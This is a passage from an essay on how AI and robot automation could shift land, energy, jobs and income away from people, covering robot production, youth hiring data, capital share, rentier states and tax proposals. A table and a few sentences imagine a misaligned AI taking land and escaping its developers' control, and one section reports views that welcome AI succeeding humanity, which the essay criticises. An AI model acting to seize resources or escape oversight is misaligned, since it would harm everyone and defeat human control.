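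A shortage of a single component can also hold back robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared the parts a robot needs with what the world's factories make. They found that cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement at the joint, are scarce. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid robot needs six of them along with other types. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them go to humanoids. But Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, so the shortage would probably delay robot production by a few years rather than prevent it.

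Tasks that robots cannot learn could be a more lasting obstacle. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links" and argue that they can keep growth slow even after machines have taken over most of the work. If building a machine takes 100 hours of labour and robots take over 95 of them, the same workforce can build 20 times as many machines. Binder thinks AI would have learned the remaining tasks by the time output had grown that much. If robots took over only 80 hours, output would stall at five times its original level. Both figures hold only if the workers robots replace can do the remaining work, and an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

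Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because companies could move to places with looser rules, as they do in Critch's story. Construction times give this argument some support. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory could open in six to nine months in China if cost didn't matter, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. The argument is weaker for mines and power lines, because mines have to be where the ore is and power lines have to reach customers.

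### Robots at work

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so there is roughly one industrial robot for every 800 workers. Production is also growing slowly. Denain and Rivière put production of robotic arms at about 570,000 in 2025, and at the recent growth rate, annual production would take eight years to double.

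Even these robots have put some people out of work. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, however, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots, so total employment did not fall.

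Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, and production has been doubling every six months. But most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work. A few have done factory or warehouse work. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. They ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in seven months. Another maker, Agility Robotics, said its humanoids had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. These figures come from the companies themselves, and both jobs consist of moving similar objects between fixed places.

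Work in homes is harder to automate because the rooms and objects vary so much. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning system scored 26%, even with credit for tasks it only partly finished. Real homes may be harder still. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "reality gap", in which robots often fail to do in the physical world what they learned in simulation. The paper adds that shared data sets are starting to ease the shortage of training data, and robot software is improving quickly, so the contest result may soon be out of date.

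Even if robots could do most manual work, building enough of them would take time. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These estimates leave out any help from the robots themselves.

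Robots could replace human labour much sooner if they helped to build more robots. Suppose half of the world's workers do physical jobs, and one robot working day and night can replace four of them. Replacing them all would take 450 million robots. At 10 million robots a year, building that many would take 45 years. If robots helped and production doubled every year, it would take less than six.

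### The people who build and run data centres

AI infrastructure still takes many people to build. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a data centre building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once completed, a typical building employs about 50 people, roughly half of them contractors. Corscale's forecast for Archbald works out at about 45 jobs per building.

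The number of workers drops from 1,500 to 50 because servers mostly run unattended, which has little to do with robots. The people who remain look after security, cooling and repairs. The industry still needs electricians, pipefitters and builders to expand, and they can demand higher pay or refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of bargaining power under full automation.

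### Measuring whether machines reproduce themselves

Robot sales could rise while people still mine the metal and make the parts, so rising sales would not show that capital had become self-replicating. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses a measure that covers the whole supply chain. This measure, the network-adjusted private capital share, is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Trammell, who is on the research team, has also discussed on Forethought's podcast how to measure self-replicating capital.

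Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, $20 to the owners of its machines and $60 to a parts supplier, which divides its income equally between workers and owners. Owners receive $20 from the maker and $30 from the supplier, so the capital share is 50%. If the maker automates its own factory completely, the share rises only to 70%, because the supplier still pays $30 in wages. It reaches 100% when nobody in the supply chain earns a wage, which would mean that machines could reproduce without human labour.

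The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. In July 2026 the capital share for electronics was flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. Growth in output and productivity was close to its historical average. The lab classified the rise in capital's share of income across the whole economy as strong evidence of a transformation, but that rise began well before generative AI. The test compares recent figures with the 2010 level, so a long-running trend can count as evidence.

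The supply-chain measure has weaknesses too. If a few robot makers became monopolies, higher profits could raise the capital share without further automation. In the early boom Binder describes, competition for human builders and factory workers could raise wages and hold that share down while robots were spreading quickly.

### Fewer jobs for young office workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed American evidence on AI and jobs in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service staff are among the most exposed workers.

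Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. This 19% shortfall is the study's headline figure, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

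This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI, and stayed flat or rose where they mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace new graduates' textbook knowledge more easily than the practical knowledge that comes with experience.

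Total employment at these firms still grew by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, so its growth was faster than the national rate. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that they have not shown AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

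### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. A manager finds it harder to train and supervise a beginner who works from home, so experienced applicants become more attractive. Their paper covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The share of new hires who were junior fell by 8 to 11 percentage points from its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026).

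The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they were identical. When Lambert and Schindler considered either ranking alone, juniors' share of new hires was about 5 percentage points lower by 2025 in occupations that ranked much higher. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors.

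The timing also supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler also cite an estimate by the economist Natalia Emanuel and colleagues that remote work can account for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same explanation and found that their gap persisted after they accounted for remote work. But Lambert and Schindler look at who gets hired, with data that end in 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count everyone employed up to June 2026. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could have prolonged it. Forked Lightning suggests a more direct link, in which remote work turned junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could then take over.

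According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations where remote work is common earn about 1.8% less an hour. He found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. But the absence of a pay cut does not rule out an effect on hiring, because the payroll study found that employers had adjusted the number of young people they employed, with little change in base pay.

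Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, but only for particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time 453 professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%. In another study, an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, since they become useful sooner, or fewer, since each can do more. Neither study shows which response is more common across the economy. In Denmark, a study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

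Surveys suggest that nearly half of American workers have used AI, but only about a fifth of firms in the Census Bureau's 2026 business surveys reported using it. Many employees use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't reorganised any jobs around it, so the full effect on employment may take years to appear.

### Signs that automation is reaching physical work

A worsening job market for young programmers would not show that robots were close to replacing builders. Electricians, cleaners and construction labourers are among the workers least exposed to language models, and employment of young people in less exposed jobs has grown. If Binder is right about the early boom, their wages might rise further just as robots began to spread. An early fall in manual employment is therefore the wrong thing to wait for. The following changes would be more informative, roughly in the order they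 might appear:

- Companies that have tried humanoids order more of them for ordinary work, and the robots run for whole shifts without human help.
- The number of human hours needed to build a megawatt of data centre or power station capacity falls sharply, even as construction grows.
- The network-adjusted capital share rises in electronics, machinery and mining together, without a matching rise in monopoly profits.
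- Pay and employment fall in manual occupations across many regions, without a recession, and the people who lose those jobs cannot find others.

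## Whom such a future would serve

Machines that built more machines without human labour could produce an enormous amount, most of which would legally belong to the machines' owners. How much other people received would depend on what governments taxed and what people without wages could afford. Much of the output might also be used by the machines themselves or benefit nobody.

### Owners of capital

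The rich have been investing for centuries without ending up with nearly all of the world's income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) attributes this to the fact that capital and labour have been complements, so each makes the other more useful. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, but workers become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. When the rich invest more, the return on capital therefore falls and wages rise.

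AI and robots could turn capital and labour into substitutes. A robot needs no worker to operate it, so owners could keep adding robots without reducing their own returns by much, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Trammell and Patel do not say when this will happen. In a note added in January 2026, they explained that people might still work and even earn very high wages. They predict that wages would become a tiny part of total income, as in Restrepo's model.

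Differences between investors would then compound. Suppose two families own equal amounts of capital, which earns 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 50 years the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. If it also has access to investments that earn 25%, it is about 217 times as rich. In the past, so much investment would have lowered returns and raised wages, but under full automation that correction disappears. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those of the richest people at the start, or their heirs, who saved most and invested for the highest long-run growth.

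Even the second family becomes 117 times as rich in this example. It falls behind only in competing for things in fixed supply. If the two families were the whole economy, both earned 20%, and land kept a constant share of income, rents would rise about 2,000-fold. The second family's income would then rent about a seventeenth as much land as before.

Most Americans would enter such a future with far less wealth than the richest. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Shares in companies, which should gain most from automation, are even more concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that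 households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Private companies, which few people can invest in, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

An ordinary house would give its owner little stake in such an economy, although property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house near Kansas City does not help produce chips, robots or energy. The very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach but would not want the house. Most of the house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people.

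Bare land might gain more value than a house. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy nearly 450 acres of pasture in Montana. If AI infrastructure made such land 100 times as expensive, the pasture would be worth $41 million. At the same price per acre, the quarter-acre plot under a house would be worth only $23,000, which is less than building lots already cost in many towns.

A house still protects its owner from being forced out by rising rents, a benefit these prices do not reflect. A trailer on a rented plot, like those at Meadowland Village, offers neither this protection nor any gain from the land.

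In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share would fall to nothing, arguing that capital's share could stop rising at 70 or 80%. Investors add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mainly because newer models make it obsolete. If investors also want 3% for waiting, a $100 machine must earn at least $33 a year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes older machines obsolete sooner. A shortage of land could also push returns below the required level.

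Albrecht gives good reasons to doubt that capital's share would be exactly 100%, but they do not rule out a share very close to it. In Restrepo's formula, labour receives only 1% of output once machines supply 99 times as much compute as people. If investment stopped there, workers would hardly notice the difference between their share and zero. If it stopped because land was scarce, much of the income would go to landowners instead of workers. Albrecht's other main objection, that a tax on capital would lower wages, matters more while people still earn much of their income from work.

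Trammell has since become more hopeful that ordinary people could invest in AI. In June 2026 he told Patel that, leaving out the smallest firms, private companies made up well under 20% of the total value of American firms. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon. But a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, commenting under the essay, expects AI systems to end up with the capital instead of anyone's heirs, because fast change would create new kinds of assets that AI would understand better than human investors could.

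Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster by importing equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. If robots could do the work anywhere, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Minerals would help only a little at first, because natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's. Trammell thinks countries outside the AI supply chain should start buying into it now, through state funds or by helping citizens invest.

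### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Governments could tax the owners and share the money, but they might have less reason to do so, a problem Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the intelligence curse. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that powerful institutions look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. If its revenue came from AI companies, it would gain more by building power stations. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

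The argument draws on rentier states, whose income comes mainly from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine's bleakest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but where nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison too far when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest falls in the world, according to Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023). Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but its infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had an autocrat who took power in that decade and still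 ruled in 2010.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised revolutionary movement and spent oil money on public services to weaken its support. Other oil states facing such threats behaved similarly. Fifteen years after a threat began, their secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one. Separatist revolts did not have this effect, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country.

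Fear of revolt might not stop a government with advanced AI from withdrawing benefits whenever it liked. Drago and Laine expect such a government to detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare systems tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. But this would deter a government only if its opponents had some chance of winning.

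Trammell and Patel suggest that even if nobody needed their work, people could keep some power because they could still do damage. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies that the obvious weapon, an engineered virus, would threaten people much more than it would threaten a state that ran on machines. A government that feared its citizens would also have a reason to keep fewer of them.

Norway is a more encouraging precedent. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. The findings on health and education are also less bleak than the word "curse" suggests. Most studies find that oil makes both worse, but Eibl and Hertog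 explain that many compare oil states with equally rich countries without oil. Because oil made the first group rich, they look worse in this comparison than they would against their own past. A few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves health and education.

Drago and Laine would watch where states get their revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine think a similar dependence on AI companies would show that the curse was taking hold. Yet Norway treats its citizens very well, and Saudi Arabia gives its citizens free schooling and health care. The measure therefore shows how far a government's incentives have shifted, but it can't predict what the government will do.

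Every oil state still needs soldiers, police, judges and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace these people as well as taxpayers, which would remove a protection that even Equatorial Guinea's citizens have in principle. The Gulf monarchies come closest to an economy in which citizens live on other people's labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, while citizens receive generous benefits. Qatar's example shows that a state can look after citizens whose work it hardly needs, but that it may offer much less to residents who are not citizens.

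How much wealth governments share could matter as much as whether they share any. Cordella and Onder (2020) found in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small part can trigger it. Direct payments to people worked best.

Voters might also act before their governments stopped needing them. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, argues that populists already win elections on much smaller grievances, so people would force redistribution long before the rich had robot armies. This is plausible if living standards fall slowly and visibly, but less so if wages rise until shortly before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

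### What abundance would offer consumers

AI developers say everyone could benefit through cheaper goods and faster science. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and so prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers. Altman expected in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the cost of intelligence would fall close to the cost of electricity.

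Neither Amodei nor Altman claims that abundance would be shared automatically. Amodei expects that the current economic system may eventually stop making sense and that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Altman warned in 2021 that most people would end up worse off than they were then unless public policy changed. Their companies would be among the main winners if policy did not change, so these admissions deserve more weight than their forecasts.

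The promise is most convincing for knowledge. Once someone has found a cure, telling a second hospital about it costs nothing, and a health service could give a cheap drug even to people with no income. But a patent can keep the price high for years. Food and housing are harder to share because each loaf or home uses land and energy that someone else could use. People could well have excellent free medicine and still be unable to afford rent.

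People without wages would need savings, shares, public services or regular payments to benefit from cheap goods. The sums might be modest compared with the economy. The world now produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year. If AI raised this tenfold, a twentieth of the total would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $7,300 a year, half of today's average output per person. That would be plenty if automation had made necessities cheap, but too little if rents had also risen tenfold.

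AI companies could keep more of the gains if they faced little competition. Imas told Patel that AI might be like electricity, where most of the benefit went to users, or like social media, where most of the profit went to the platforms. He thought the result would depend partly on whether freely available models stayed only six to nine months behind the best ones. The same AI could therefore be worth very different amounts to society, so *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats ownership as part of how an economy produces value rather than as something to correct afterwards.

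OpenAI once promised to share its gains much more widely. It capped its investors' profits so that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent for the benefit of humanity. Drago and Laine criticised its plan to remove the cap. OpenAI removed it in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the shares instead. That stake could still be worth a great deal, but under the cap the non-profit would have received nearly all of the profit if AGI took over most of the economy.

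AI could also replace workers without creating much wealth to share. If a company replaces someone earning $100,000 a year with software that costs $95,000, it saves only $5,000, far too little to compensate her. Trammell thinks this stage would be short, because AI able to do so many jobs would soon make the economy grow quickly. Imas is more worried about a slow decline. Companies took about 20 years to automate telephone exchanges after 1920, and many operators moved into worse-paid work. Imas said that governments respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment, but that a gradual loss of good jobs may never look like an emergency.

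### The machines as beneficiaries

An AI could benefit from owning land and energy only if its life could go well or badly for it. Philosophers usually connect this to consciousness, or to having desires that matter to the one who has them. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems might realistically meet such a standard in the near future. Nobody knows how to test whether an AI meets it. A chatbot's statement that it is happy is weak evidence because its developers trained it on what people write about their own feelings.

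If some AI systems had welfare, a future that was terrible for people might still contain a great deal of good. Trammell told Patel that someone who wanted as much happiness as possible in the universe might spend a fortune creating happy digital minds. Those minds would benefit from such a future, but their needs would compete with people's because each mind would use compute.

Growth alone would not show that anyone was benefiting. Patel pointed out that whatever reinvests the most will come to own the most, whether or not it enjoys anything. His extreme example was the von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself and sends them further. Probes with no feelings could fill a galaxy without benefiting anyone. Even the economic statistics would depend on how people classified the probes. Trammell explained that if the law recognised a probe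 as a person, its spending on new probes would be part of the economy, much like a person's spending on a concert.

### Those who welcome succession by AI

Some people think humanity should accept AI as its successor. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), said in a 2023 talk, "We should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it." He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children" and wanted people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

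Sutton set out his reasoning in an interview with Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that AI or technologically enhanced people would inevitably take over, and he thought people should be proud of having started this.

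The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, wrote in 2022 that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They dismissed the worry that humanity's successors might feel nothing, because they expected conscious minds to have an evolutionary advantage over unconscious ones.

Much of the argument depends on that expectation, which nobody has shown to be true. In Bostrom's scenario, a civilisation without consciousness grows because experience is inefficient. Yudkowsky raised a related objection in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He accepted that minds could be very different from ours, but he thought a future would be almost worthless unless it inherited human values in detail, including ones as easy to overlook as boredom. Without boredom, a mind might repeat its single best experience forever.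 Sutton's four steps address neither point. Even if they correctly predict succession, they do not show that it will be good.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suspects that such views spread partly because they are comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argued that people who build AI and fear its effects can relieve the tension by deciding that replacing humanity would be noble or inevitable. This may explain why the idea is popular, but it does not refute it. The stronger objection is that a few AI developers would be choosing successors for billions of people, most of whom have never been asked for their consent. Parents, by contrast, usually choose to have children and help them, and the children do not normally need to take other people's homes.

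### Who gains, who loses and who decides

The four views differ in how much protection ownership gives people and in who could still change the outcome.

| View | Who gains | Who loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outbids people | Owners of land, energy and AI companies | People who live on wages and rent their homes | Buyers and sellers, within laws that governments can still change |
| The economy stops needing people | Owners and customers at first; later perhaps nobody | Workers and citizens, then owners who can no longer control their companies | Company boards and governments at first, then AI systems under pressure to compete |
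| A misaligned AI takes the land | The AI, if it has welfare; otherwise nobody | Everyone, including the people who built it | A few developers and governments until they lose control, then the AI |
| People keep paid work | Workers whose time saves compute or whose company people value, and owners | People whose skills lose their value, and tenants if land becomes scarce | Employers and customers, and voters if they limit AI's use of resources |

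A family that owned farmland and shares in AI companies could do very well under the first and last views. Under the second, it could do so only if it kept control of what it owned. Under the third, the family and its tenants would lose everything.

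## What could keep land, energy and income for people

Households that own neither land nor shares would need some other protection against richer bidders. Smith proposes either reserving some natural resources for people or sharing AI's income so that people can afford them. Both could help if owners and AI systems obey the law, but neither would stop a misaligned AI that could ignore it. The two proposals also work differently once land is scarce.

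### Why a fixed payment may not secure land

Suppose an island has 100 equal plots and 50 households, each of which needs one plot to live on. Machine owners will rent all the remaining plots, so the rent depends on what a machine can earn there. The government could pay each household $40,000 a year, collect half of all land rent and divide it equally among the households, or reserve 50 plots for homes.

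| Rent that machine owners offer for a plot | Plots a household can rent with $40,000 | Plots it can rent with its share of land rent | Plots reserved for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

A tax of half the rent on 100 plots would cover the rent on 50 plots, one for each household, however high rents go. Landlords can't pass the tax on, because they already charge as much as anyone will pay and can't move their land elsewhere. The $40,000 payment would keep up with rents only if the government raised it as fast as they rose. Even a payment set at a fixed share of the island's total income would fall behind if rent took a growing part of that income.

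A household that receives a share of the rent can also leave the island and keep the money, a choice that a reserved plot doesn't give. Reserving plots takes no cash from the government, but it has a hidden cost in the income the land could otherwise earn. At an annual rent of $1 million a plot, machine owners would pay $50 million a year for the 50 reserved plots, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against the reserve.

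### A limit on energy for data centres

In his 2024 exchange with Newman, Smith said that protecting human jobs would not take many regulations, because limiting the energy that goes to data centres would be "the one simple super-regulation". The limit would keep compute scarce even if chips stopped being scarce, and stop AI's owners from bidding up the price of energy. When he reposted his original essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he supported laws to keep AI from using too much energy or land, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He did not suggest a figure.

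American data centres already use more than 7% of the country's electricity, according to Smith. If Congress capped them at 10%, everyone else could count on the other 90%. But better chips do more work with the same energy, so the amount of AI could keep growing under the cap. The cap would therefore protect households' electricity more reliably than their wages.

Moving data centres abroad would also do little to protect wages, since they could still serve American customers by cable. Americans would keep their electricity but lose the tax revenue. Food could also become expensive, because farmers sell it on a world market. If solar panels covered farmland in other countries, American farmers could earn more by exporting their crops, as grain merchants did in India in the 1870s.

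### Zoning, priority on the grid and tenants' rights

Zoning can keep data centre developers out of the bidding for a piece of land, so its price depends on what farmers or homebuyers will pay. Officials can undo this by rezoning, as they did in Mason County, Kentucky. A developer can also move to a county without zoning. And a landlord can still evict tenants to build expensive flats, because zoning restricts what people do with land, not who lives there.

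Giving households priority on the grid protects them when electricity runs short. A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires customers that draw 75 MW or more to cut their use when the grid needs it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). This helps keep households supplied in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what they pay the rest of the time.

A standard contract that Texas regulators proposed in November 2026 would make large customers pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Some politicians would go further and make data centres supply their own power. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* that Musk's operations in Memphis show big problems with that solution. The gas turbines in nearby Southaven reduce demand on the grid, but neighbours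 have to live with their noise.

Tenants' rights apply at the last stage of displacement, when a landlord has found a better-paying use for the land. In Massachusetts, residents of a mobile home park can buy it by matching an outside offer, but that is hard when the other bidder is a data centre developer. At $65,000 an acre, the price in Archbald, 25 households would need $52,000 each to buy a 20-acre park. A right to stay until they agreed to leave would cost them nothing, and the developer would have to offer each household enough to win its consent. If the developer went abroad instead, the tenants would keep their homes. But this right would not help people still looking for a home, and it might lead landlords to offer fewer plots.

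### Taxes on capital and land

A tax on capital applies earlier in the chain, where income moves from workers to the owners of machines. Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on large fortunes would be essentially the only way to limit inequality under full automation. The tax would slow growth by discouraging saving, because growth under full automation would come mainly from reinvested profits. They would put more of the burden on large inheritances, since people seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own.

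Capital can also leave a country that taxes it, and full automation would make leaving easier. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, it takes no more than a year. Factories today need skilled workers, which limits where they can be built, but robot factories could operate in empty deserts, in international waters or in space.

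Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a worldwide tax. But Trammell and Patel fear that a country that refused to join might attract so much capital that it soon outgrew all the others combined. It could then be too powerful for the others to punish.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount there is. But a government can't collect more than the rent. Natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income, so even a tax that took all of those earnings would raise about $6 trillion a year, or $730 for each person. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Assessors would also have to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

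The revenue would therefore be small while rents were low and grow as Barnett's bidders drove them up. If the bidders then moved abroad, revenue and rents would fall together, so each household's share on the imaginary island would still cover one plot. This makes a land tax safer than a capital tax for people who need somewhere to live, although it would leave most of the income from machines with their owners for decades.

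### A tax on AI use

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, proposes a tax on these sales. If a customer in Greece used $1 of tokens and the rate was 10%, the AI company would owe Greece ten cents. The company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre, because the tax depends on where the customer is. Countries without their own AI companies could collect it too.

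Companies would have an incentive to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud providers, the firms that rent out the computers, check the numbers in up to three stages:

1. The provider tries to verify the count from its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show auditors how the model produced its answers.

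Researchers have not solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now auditors would have to rely on the third. A company that ran a free model on its own computers would have no cloud provider to check it. Irwin and colleagues suggest a registry of advanced chips to close this gap. They also expect the United States or China to resist, since American officials threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. A large group of countries, such as the European Union, would be harder to threaten.

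The tax has a more basic limit, because it would apply only to final consumption. To avoid discouraging investment, it would exempt AI services that businesses bought from one another. Suppose people buy $1 trillion of AI services a year and companies buy another $9 trillion. A 10% tax would then raise $100 billion, rather than the $1 trillion it would raise if it covered both. The tax would raise almost nothing from Alexander's steel loop or any other machine-to-machine economy. Irwin and colleagues accept this and design the tax for a period in which people remain the main consumers. It could replace some of the revenue lost as wages fell, but it would offer little protection against companies that no longer sold to people.

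### Public stakes and regular payments

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could give people part of the income that had moved to owners. It could invest in many countries, so it would keep earning if data centres moved abroad, unless a foreign government taxed or seized its shares. Trammell and Patel would rather spread ownership among individuals, because this spreads power as well as income. They suggest helping small investors pool their savings and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. They also think governments might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital, since someone who sold all her shares in an economy without wages could not earn them back.

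A regular payment can shrink even in a democracy whose residents have jobs and votes, as happened in Alaska. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, under a formula set by law. After oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the budget did not have to follow the formula.

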